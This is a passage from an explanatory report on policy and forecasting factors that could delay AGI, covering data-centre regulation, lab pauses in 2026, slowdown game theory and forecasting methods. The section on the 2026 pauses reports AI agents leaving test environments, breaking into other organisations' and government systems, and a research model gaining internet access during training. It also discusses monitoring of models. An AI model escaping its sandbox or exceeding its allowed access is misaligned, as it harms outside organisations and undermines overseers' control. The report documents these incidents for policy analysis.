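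California came closer to regulating training in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a very large model, to have a way to shut it down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Even SB 1047 set no maximum for training compute, so its main effect on when AGI arrives would probably have come from lawsuits and extra safety work.

### The comparison with nuclear power

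Opposition and regulation slowed nuclear power. In 1971 an American court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to review the environmental effects of each reactor more thoroughly, which delayed licences. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators required changes to reactors that were already under construction. Some plants took more than ten years to build, and interest on their loans made them far more expensive.

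Opponents even stopped finished reactors. Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% in 1978 not to switch on the plant at Zwentendorf. At Shoreham, on Long Island, local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the owner agreed in 1989 to close the $6 billion plant before it operated commercially. The decline also had economic causes. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive.

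Like nuclear reactors, data centres are large and visible, they need permits, and neighbours can organise against them. Texas's refusal to approve switching them on resembles what happened at Shoreham. But most of the current pauses exempt projects already under construction, and a data centre can go up in under two years, so opponents have less time to act than they do with a reactor.

A nuclear plant also needed a licence from a single federal regulator to operate. No American agency licenses the training of AI models. Opponents of AI have to block data centres instead, through hundreds of local and state authorities with different rules, and a developer refused in one state can try another.

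Unlike a power plant, which needs power lines to reach its customers, a data centre can serve customers on another continent. The day after the American elections, Google announced plans to invest $15 billion in Malaysia. But moving abroad has limits, because the United States now requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, and local people in other countries object too. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Google had to stop work on two sites in Finland after protests led to an environmental review.

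AI laboratories have more reason to pay whatever a community or state demands than utilities planning nuclear plants did. Those utilities could burn coal instead, but AI laboratories have no similar substitute for compute.

### Could clear rules speed AI up?

Some rules help developers by setting out how to get approval. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about candidates who want conditions than about those who want a pause, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and then build. In May, for example, Texas regulators approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on the condition that it could cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request from ERCOT.

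Stricter rules can also remove speculative projects from the queue. From January, Virginia will require large electricity customers to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A one-gigawatt campus could need up to $1.5 billion, which a company with real customers can usually raise but a speculator often can't. Rystad Energy expects such requirements to have a more lasting effect than the pauses, mainly on projects its forecast already excluded.

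Companies are also trying to win back public trust. OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and grid connections, publish its water and energy use, and stop asking officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said a newly elected Democratic governor who had campaigned on data centres had asked to meet the company so that the jobs wouldn't go elsewhere. This suggests some pauses may end in a deal, though it is one executive's account.

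The evidence that trust in AI leads to more investment is weaker. People in China are more positive about AI than Americans, yet American companies invest far more in it. Rules can also discourage new products. After the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and other economists. Many of the lost apps had few users, which limited the damage.

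Even if clear rules did increase investment, AGI would come only slightly sooner. If they gave the leading laboratories 10% more compute, it would come about two weeks sooner. Rules would have a larger effect if they prevented a long national pause, which would delay AGI by several months.

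## Can laboratories and governments slow AI development on purpose?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in 2026 after security incidents. The pauses lasted between eleven days and several weeks while other work continued, so they probably changed the date of AGI very little. A long slowdown that included every leading developer could delay AGI by many months, but nobody has agreed to one.

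### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It dropped this commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its new policy, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

It paused some work anyway, and so did OpenAI. Over the summer, AI agents from both companies left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training.

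After the first incident, in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

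Anthropic seemed less inclined to stop. In mid-August it said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But two weeks later, it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

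OpenAI paused training again on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

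In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within the limits of its instructions. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

### What the pauses cost

| What stopped | What continued | Longest delay it could have caused |
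|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release (summer) | Smaller training runs, testing and products | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (until 28 August) | The same | 39 days, if the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning (summer) | Its other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | Security testing | 11 days |
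| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of its replacement | 17 to 47 days for customers |

Most of the true delays must be shorter than the pauses themselves. OpenAI wrote in its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, training or customer products. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, while the largest run was on hold. If the paused work accounted for half of OpenAI's progress, a share chosen only for illustration, the two-week and eleven-day pauses would together have set the company back by about 12 days, and the hold on the large run by perhaps another week or two.

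OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and came within three points of it on Artificial Analysis' index. Since competitors kept working, the first AGI would arrive later only if OpenAI was going to build it and nobody else was close behind.

The new safeguards may delay AGI more than the pauses. OpenAI now runs software that monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. If all of a laboratory's work needed 20% more compute, then by the rule for one-time gains, AGI would come log(1.2) / log(15) = 0.07 years later, or about 25 days. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

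### Calls for a joint slowdown

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that laboratories accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and see its internal data. He also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

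Neither promise limits how fast a company trains or releases models. Anthropic may still slow down, but it warns investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position amounts to letting each company decide when to wait, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

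President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reports. He argued that those who wanted to stop American progress did so because the country was far ahead of China.

Even so, the Trump administration reached two AI safety agreements in September. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. Then, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

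These agreements don't slow anyone down now, but they could make a later slowdown easier, because governments and companies would already have people to call and auditors who know the laboratories.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, they get 5 each. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. But each developer that races adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Allowing for that risk, they can expect these payoffs:

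| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1.6, B gets 6.4 |
| **A races** | A gets 6.4, B gets 1.6 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by racing whether or not B slows down. Racing gets A 6.4 instead of 5 if B slows down, and 3 instead of 1.6 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this the "prisoner's dilemma". Anthropic's old pledge committed it to slowing down whatever its competitors did, which in this example could leave it with 1.6.

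Greater fear of accidents can change the result. If each racing developer added 40 percentage points to the risk, a developer racing alone would get 4.8, less than the 5 it would get if both slowed down. If its rival raced, it would get 1.2 by slowing down and 1 by racing. But both developers have to share this fear for both to slow down. If B believes each racing developer adds 40 points and A believes the figure is 20, B slows down and A races.

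Verification helps even when the risk is only 20 points. Suppose the developers agree to slow down for a year, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. If B catches A after six months, A gets the benefits of racing alone for half the year and of a mutual race for the other half. That averages 4.7, so A would have done better to keep the agreement. By the same reasoning, neither developer gains by cheating if the other finds out within about seven months.

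An agreement is also easier to keep with fewer developers. If each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% for two developers, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

The example makes restraint look harder than it was in 2026, when OpenAI paused without any agreement. A company whose agents have attacked someone has strong private reasons to fix the problem, because another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. It also loses much less of the market by pausing for two weeks than by slowing down for a year. But these reasons apply only to harm that the company expects to suffer itself, and they weaken once it thinks it has fixed the problem.

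Governments could weaken the incentive to race by fining anyone who did. But a purely American rule would work for only a few months if Chinese laboratories kept going and caught up.

### Chips and ideas pile up during a pause

Critics of a pause say it would delay AI development by less time than the pause itself lasts. While developers wait, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated chips and algorithms to progress quickly for a while. This stored-up potential is called an overhang.

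The effect of a pause depends on what stops. The table below shows the effect of a one-year pause, assuming that compute usually grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. "Half speed" means that algorithms become only 1.7 times as efficient over the year.

| During the one-year pause | Effective compute available afterwards | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | 15 times as much | Close to zero |
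| Large runs stop, and algorithms improve at half speed | 8.7 times as much | 2 months |
| Large runs and growth in compute stop | 3 times as much | 7 months |
| Large runs and growth in compute stop, and algorithms improve at half speed | 1.7 times as much | 10 months |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because researchers learn from large training runs and would have fewer results to study during a pause. Developers would also need weeks or months after the pause to train the model they had postponed. With no new models to sell, they might order fewer chips, which would shrink the overhang.

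An overhang also makes progress more sudden. In the first row, developers could go straight from today's models to one trained with fifteen times the effective compute, without a year's experience of the models in between. Supporters of a pause reply that a year spent improving safeguards could be worthwhile even if AGI arrived on almost the same date. That depends on whether safety researchers can make progress without newer models to test.

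A pause on building chips, as in the third and fourth rows, would avoid most of the overhang. It would affect compute in much the same way as a one-year stoppage in Taiwan. It might also be easier to enforce than a limit on training, because nearly every leading chip depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. But chipmakers could use the year to build more factories and then produce chips faster than before, so the pause would have to cover factory construction too. Algorithms would still improve unless researchers stopped work. Companies that were about to spend around a trillion dollars a year on AI would also fight such a ban much harder than a two-week delay.

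### What outsiders could check

Training compute is easy to define but a poor measure of what a model can do. OpenAI very likely used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The improvement came from better methods after pretraining.

A fixed limit on compute would therefore become looser every year. If developers' compute stopped growing but algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, a four-year wait for AGI would grow to about ten years. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

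Chips are easier to count than training runs because they come from few factories and the largest sites that house them are visible from space, but some still go missing. Smugglers may have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, enough to complete a training run about twelve times as large as Grok 4's if they were gathered in one place. If the chips were H100s, that site would draw roughly 1.1 gigawatts, so it would be hard to hide. Spreading them over many small sites would make them harder to find but also harder to use for a single run.

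Inspectors outside a data centre can see that it is busy but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Embedded evaluators could check training records, staff and experiments directly. OpenAI had begun embedding evaluators by November, though Mowshowitz calls them only "somewhat embedded". Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. For example, other laboratories couldn't use METR's report to check whether Anthropic was keeping to a shared limit, because Anthropic had redacted parts of it.

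### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test material is a held-out part of OpenAI's own code, which the models don't see in training. The score is

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect prediction would score 0. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test. The last column below converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

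| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score they won't go beyond until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for going further is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He worries that AI could produce many improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts safety research would keep up.

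The proposal has some advantages over a limit on compute. Perplexity reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips, whether people or AI systems made the improvements. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

But perplexity measures only the gains from pretraining, so a limit on it alone would miss those from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Citing OpenAI's own figures, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they came almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

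Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. A company that divides text differently would need another measure, such as prediction error per byte. Developers would also need a test that outsiders keep secret, since a model can get a misleadingly good score if the test material is in its training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a good score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

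Nobody knows the best possible score at predicting text, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that score, OpenAI expects smaller improvements in it to bring larger gains in ability. Regulators would then have to set limits on the score in very small steps, at the stage when mistakes would matter most.

Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Altman supports the idea, and Microsoft has promised to keep sharing its progress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Anthropic had not published comparable scores by the end of November. Mowshowitz suspects it can't easily do so before 14 December, when legal restrictions on what it can say after selling shares are due to end.

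## How do forecasters combine these factors into a date?

Some forecasters list everything AGI requires and multiply the probabilities. Others extend trends in computing power and AI's abilities, or ask experts for a date. Most of these forecasts leave out wars, new laws and deliberate pauses, which by itself makes their dates too early.

### Multiplying probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They entered the essay in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by then at roughly 10% to 45%. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

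| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't cause a delay past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
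| Early AGI systems don't cause one, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't cause one | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't cause one | 90% | 0.4% |
| An economic depression doesn't cause one | 95% | 0.4% |

The technical steps alone bring the chance down to 1.1%. The other five cut that by 62%, to 0.4%. On a logarithmic scale, these five account for 18% of the total reduction, while the cost of running the AI accounts for a third.

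For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. For a depression, they multiplied a 10% chance of one occurring by a 50% chance that it would cause a long enough delay. Their figure for regulation is a guess.

These delays matter so much because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that AGI, if it arrives by 2043, will probably arrive in the last five years before that date. A delay of a few years would then push it past the deadline. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of these risks. Without that correction, even someone certain of all five technical steps would get only a 38% chance of AGI by 2043.

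Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the later ones don't assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating the race as six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who survives five stages is probably strong enough to have a better than even chance in the sixth. Similarly, AI that can learn almost any task could help design chips and robots, which would make those later steps more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they raised some later probabilities for such reasons, but they expect AI to speed up heavy industry only slowly.

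The steps can also compensate for one another; better algorithms, for example, need fewer chips. Suppose AGI depends on the total of five independent scores, each equally likely to be above or below average. There is only a 3% chance that all five are above average, but a 50% chance that their total is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this by combining software and hardware in their estimate of running costs, but they still treat algorithms and fast learning as separate steps.

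Small errors in the individual estimates also compound. Lowering the probability of each of ten steps from 90% to 80% cuts the combined probability from 35% to 11%. The last five rows also include only events that could delay AGI, not ones that could bring it forward, such as a government crash programme.

The method can also produce larger probabilities when every step has more time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get a 41% chance of AGI by 2100.

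Several of their technical assumptions now look too pessimistic. They estimated that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which would take 100,000 to a million H100 chips at a few dollars an hour each. They allowed that AGI might need ten thousand times more or less computing power than that. AI models now complete many programming tasks that take a person a day, using far fewer than 100,000 chips per task. This makes the low end of the range much more likely, though it doesn't show that AI could do every job so cheaply.

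Chip production has also shifted towards AI faster than they expected. They estimated that Nvidia used about 0.5% of the world's most advanced chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips from all companies now take up around half. They also gave self-driving cars as an example of slow progress, but Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

Their doubts about learning have held up better, since AI still struggles with work where feedback is slow or unclear. Robots also lag behind, but AGI doesn't need them if it is defined by cognitive work. If a forecaster today removed the robot step, gave each of the other four technical steps an 80% chance and halved each risk of delay, the result would be 26% instead of 0.4%. The method's estimate is therefore only as reliable as the rough guesses behind it.

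### Extending trends

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, starts from the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. At that pace, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. The report concludes that investment, data, chips and electricity could probably support this growth. It then extrapolates benchmark scores that are already rising.

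Epoch AI considers three kinds of change most likely to break the trend:

- investors lose confidence, or governments regulate AI tightly;
- chips or energy run short;
- AI takes over a substantial part of AI research.

The last would probably speed up progress, and the others would slow it down. The report also mentions war and a general economic downturn as threats to investment.

Extending trends in compute and benchmark scores doesn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs or whether benchmarks cover the hardest parts of human work. Forecasters also have no trend to extend for tasks on which AI hasn't begun to improve. One report gave the example of proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. 80,000 Hours reports that by September 2026, AI had solved six of the 50 unsolved research problems on Epoch AI's list. A forecast based on benchmark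 trends can miss an ability like this until shortly before it appears.

Even where trends exist, they can mislead forecasters. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours reviewer predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark's hardest tier. *AI in 2030* came closer, suggesting that AI could solve such benchmarks as early as 2027. But mathematics is easy to check, so these surprises are weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to run a project with unclear goals.

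80,000 Hours bases its probabilities for AGI on how long the growth in inputs can last. AI chips can double their share of advanced chip production only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need ASML's lithography machines. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. Adding a 30% yearly improvement in chips gives the review's figure of about 50% yearly growth in compute. The supply of new researchers would probably start to run short in the early 2030s. Progress that used to take two years could then take five to seven.

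AI could prevent this slowdown by earning enough to pay for a much larger chip industry, or by doing the research itself. Revenue from the leading AI models is about $100 billion a year and has been growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion in under three years. If it tripled each year instead, it would take a little over four. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI earning that much could do most remote work.

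The review therefore predicts that AI will either sustain its own progress by around 2028–2032 or slow down, and that the yearly chance of reaching AGI would fall after that. Its author gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes, but says each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points.

In this argument, funding and technical progress depend on each other. If AI stays poor at long, messy projects, its revenue will stop growing once it has automated the work that is easy to check. Investors would then have little reason to pay for the extra compute that might have made AI better at those projects.

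The probabilities assume no major pause. A footnote discusses the risk that Taiwan is invaded before 2030, which Metaculus put at 25% in February 2025. The review doesn't show how this risk affects the three scenarios. If the 40% for the fast scenario doesn't include it, and an invasion would rule out that scenario half the time, the 40% should be 35%.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will be able to automate its own development. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using to write software. The group's model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

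In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. 80,000 Hours reports that the group expects AI to surpass human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after the automated coder. Counting from Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median, that would be between mid-2029 and mid-2031.

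In the model, growth in compute and human research labour slows over time, so if AI doesn't reach the milestone while both are growing quickly, it could take much longer to get there. The AI Futures Project explains that a year of disappointing progress could make the forecasters less certain of the date, because the remaining possible dates would be spread over more years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use their own judgement to adjust the model's results. In a discussion published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that their biggest difference outside the model is intuition. Progress in coding agents makes Kokotajlo feel that the automated coder will arrive in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. Their forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay these dates.

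### Asking experts

Experts can consider any factor they like, but a date alone doesn't show which ones they considered. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 AI researchers, asked directly how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on larger and more accessible training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

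In the survey presented in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen less, and least if researchers had put in less effort or algorithms had improved less. But their answers for the five inputs were fairly similar, and they considered all five important. This is some evidence against the view that cheap computing drives nearly all progress in AI.

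It is weak evidence, though, because suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. "Half the fall in computing costs" is ambiguous. If performance per dollar rises by 32% a year, computing that costs $100 at the start of a decade costs $6 at the end. Halving the fall in price would leave the cost at $53, while halving the rate of improvement would leave it at $25. The inputs also depend on one another, since a laboratory with half the funding can afford fewer chips and researchers.

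The survey's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But when asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2116. Such a large gap between answers to two similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when AGI would arrive. The 2047 date is also conditional on science continuing without a disruption such as a major war.

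The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, but its experts' figures put the chance that it won't at 20%. Including that chance moves the median to around 2057. By that year, AGI would have a 62.5% chance (0.5/0.8) of having arrived if it arrives this century, which is halfway between the 50% chance by 2050 and the 75% chance by 2065. The calculation is rough because it treats the panel's median answers as one person's forecast.

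### What the forecasts leave out

The last column below shows how each omission alone would bias the forecast. Other errors could outweigh it.

| Forecast | Factors it models | What it leaves out or assumes | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Algorithms, costs, robots, chips, power, regulation, war, pandemics, depression | Little acceleration from AI research; few ways for one strength to offset another weakness | Too late |
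| *AI in 2030* (gives no AGI date) | Compute, investment, data, chips, energy | AI taking over much of AI research | Progress looks too slow |
| | | War, a downturn or tight regulation | Progress looks too fast |
| 80,000 Hours | Compute, revenue, researchers, AI's help with research | No major pause; no separate figures for war or recession | Too early |
| AI Futures Project | Time horizons, compute, researchers, AI's help with research | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Too early |
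| AI Impacts, 2047 date | Whatever each respondent considers | No disruption to science | Too early |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Whatever each expert considers | The weight of each factor is unknown | Unclear |

Political events are hard to include in a forecast because they have no trend to extend. Epoch AI can plot 14 years of growth in training compute, but there is no similar record of wars over chip factories or bans on training AI.

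Wars, depressions and pandemics also matter less to a forecast of the next few years than to a longer one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40% over about 20 years, of a depression at 10%, and of a pandemic as bad as the Spanish flu at 18%. If these risks are independent and spread evenly over time, the chance of at least one such event is 56% in 20 years but only 15% in four. Leaving them out therefore has little effect on a median date around 2030, but would move a median around 2050 much more.

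Regulation and deliberate pauses become more likely as AI becomes more capable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the chance of regulation to rise massively once computers could think and talk and were quickly getting cheaper. To account for this, a forecaster would have to predict how governments will react to AI systems that don't exist yet, and how much those reactions will delay later systems.

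Some forecasters also have a good reason to leave policy out. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and it can't learn that from a date that already assumes a slowdown. But people often repeat these forecasts without saying that they leave policy out, which makes them sound like predictions that no government or company will slow AI down.
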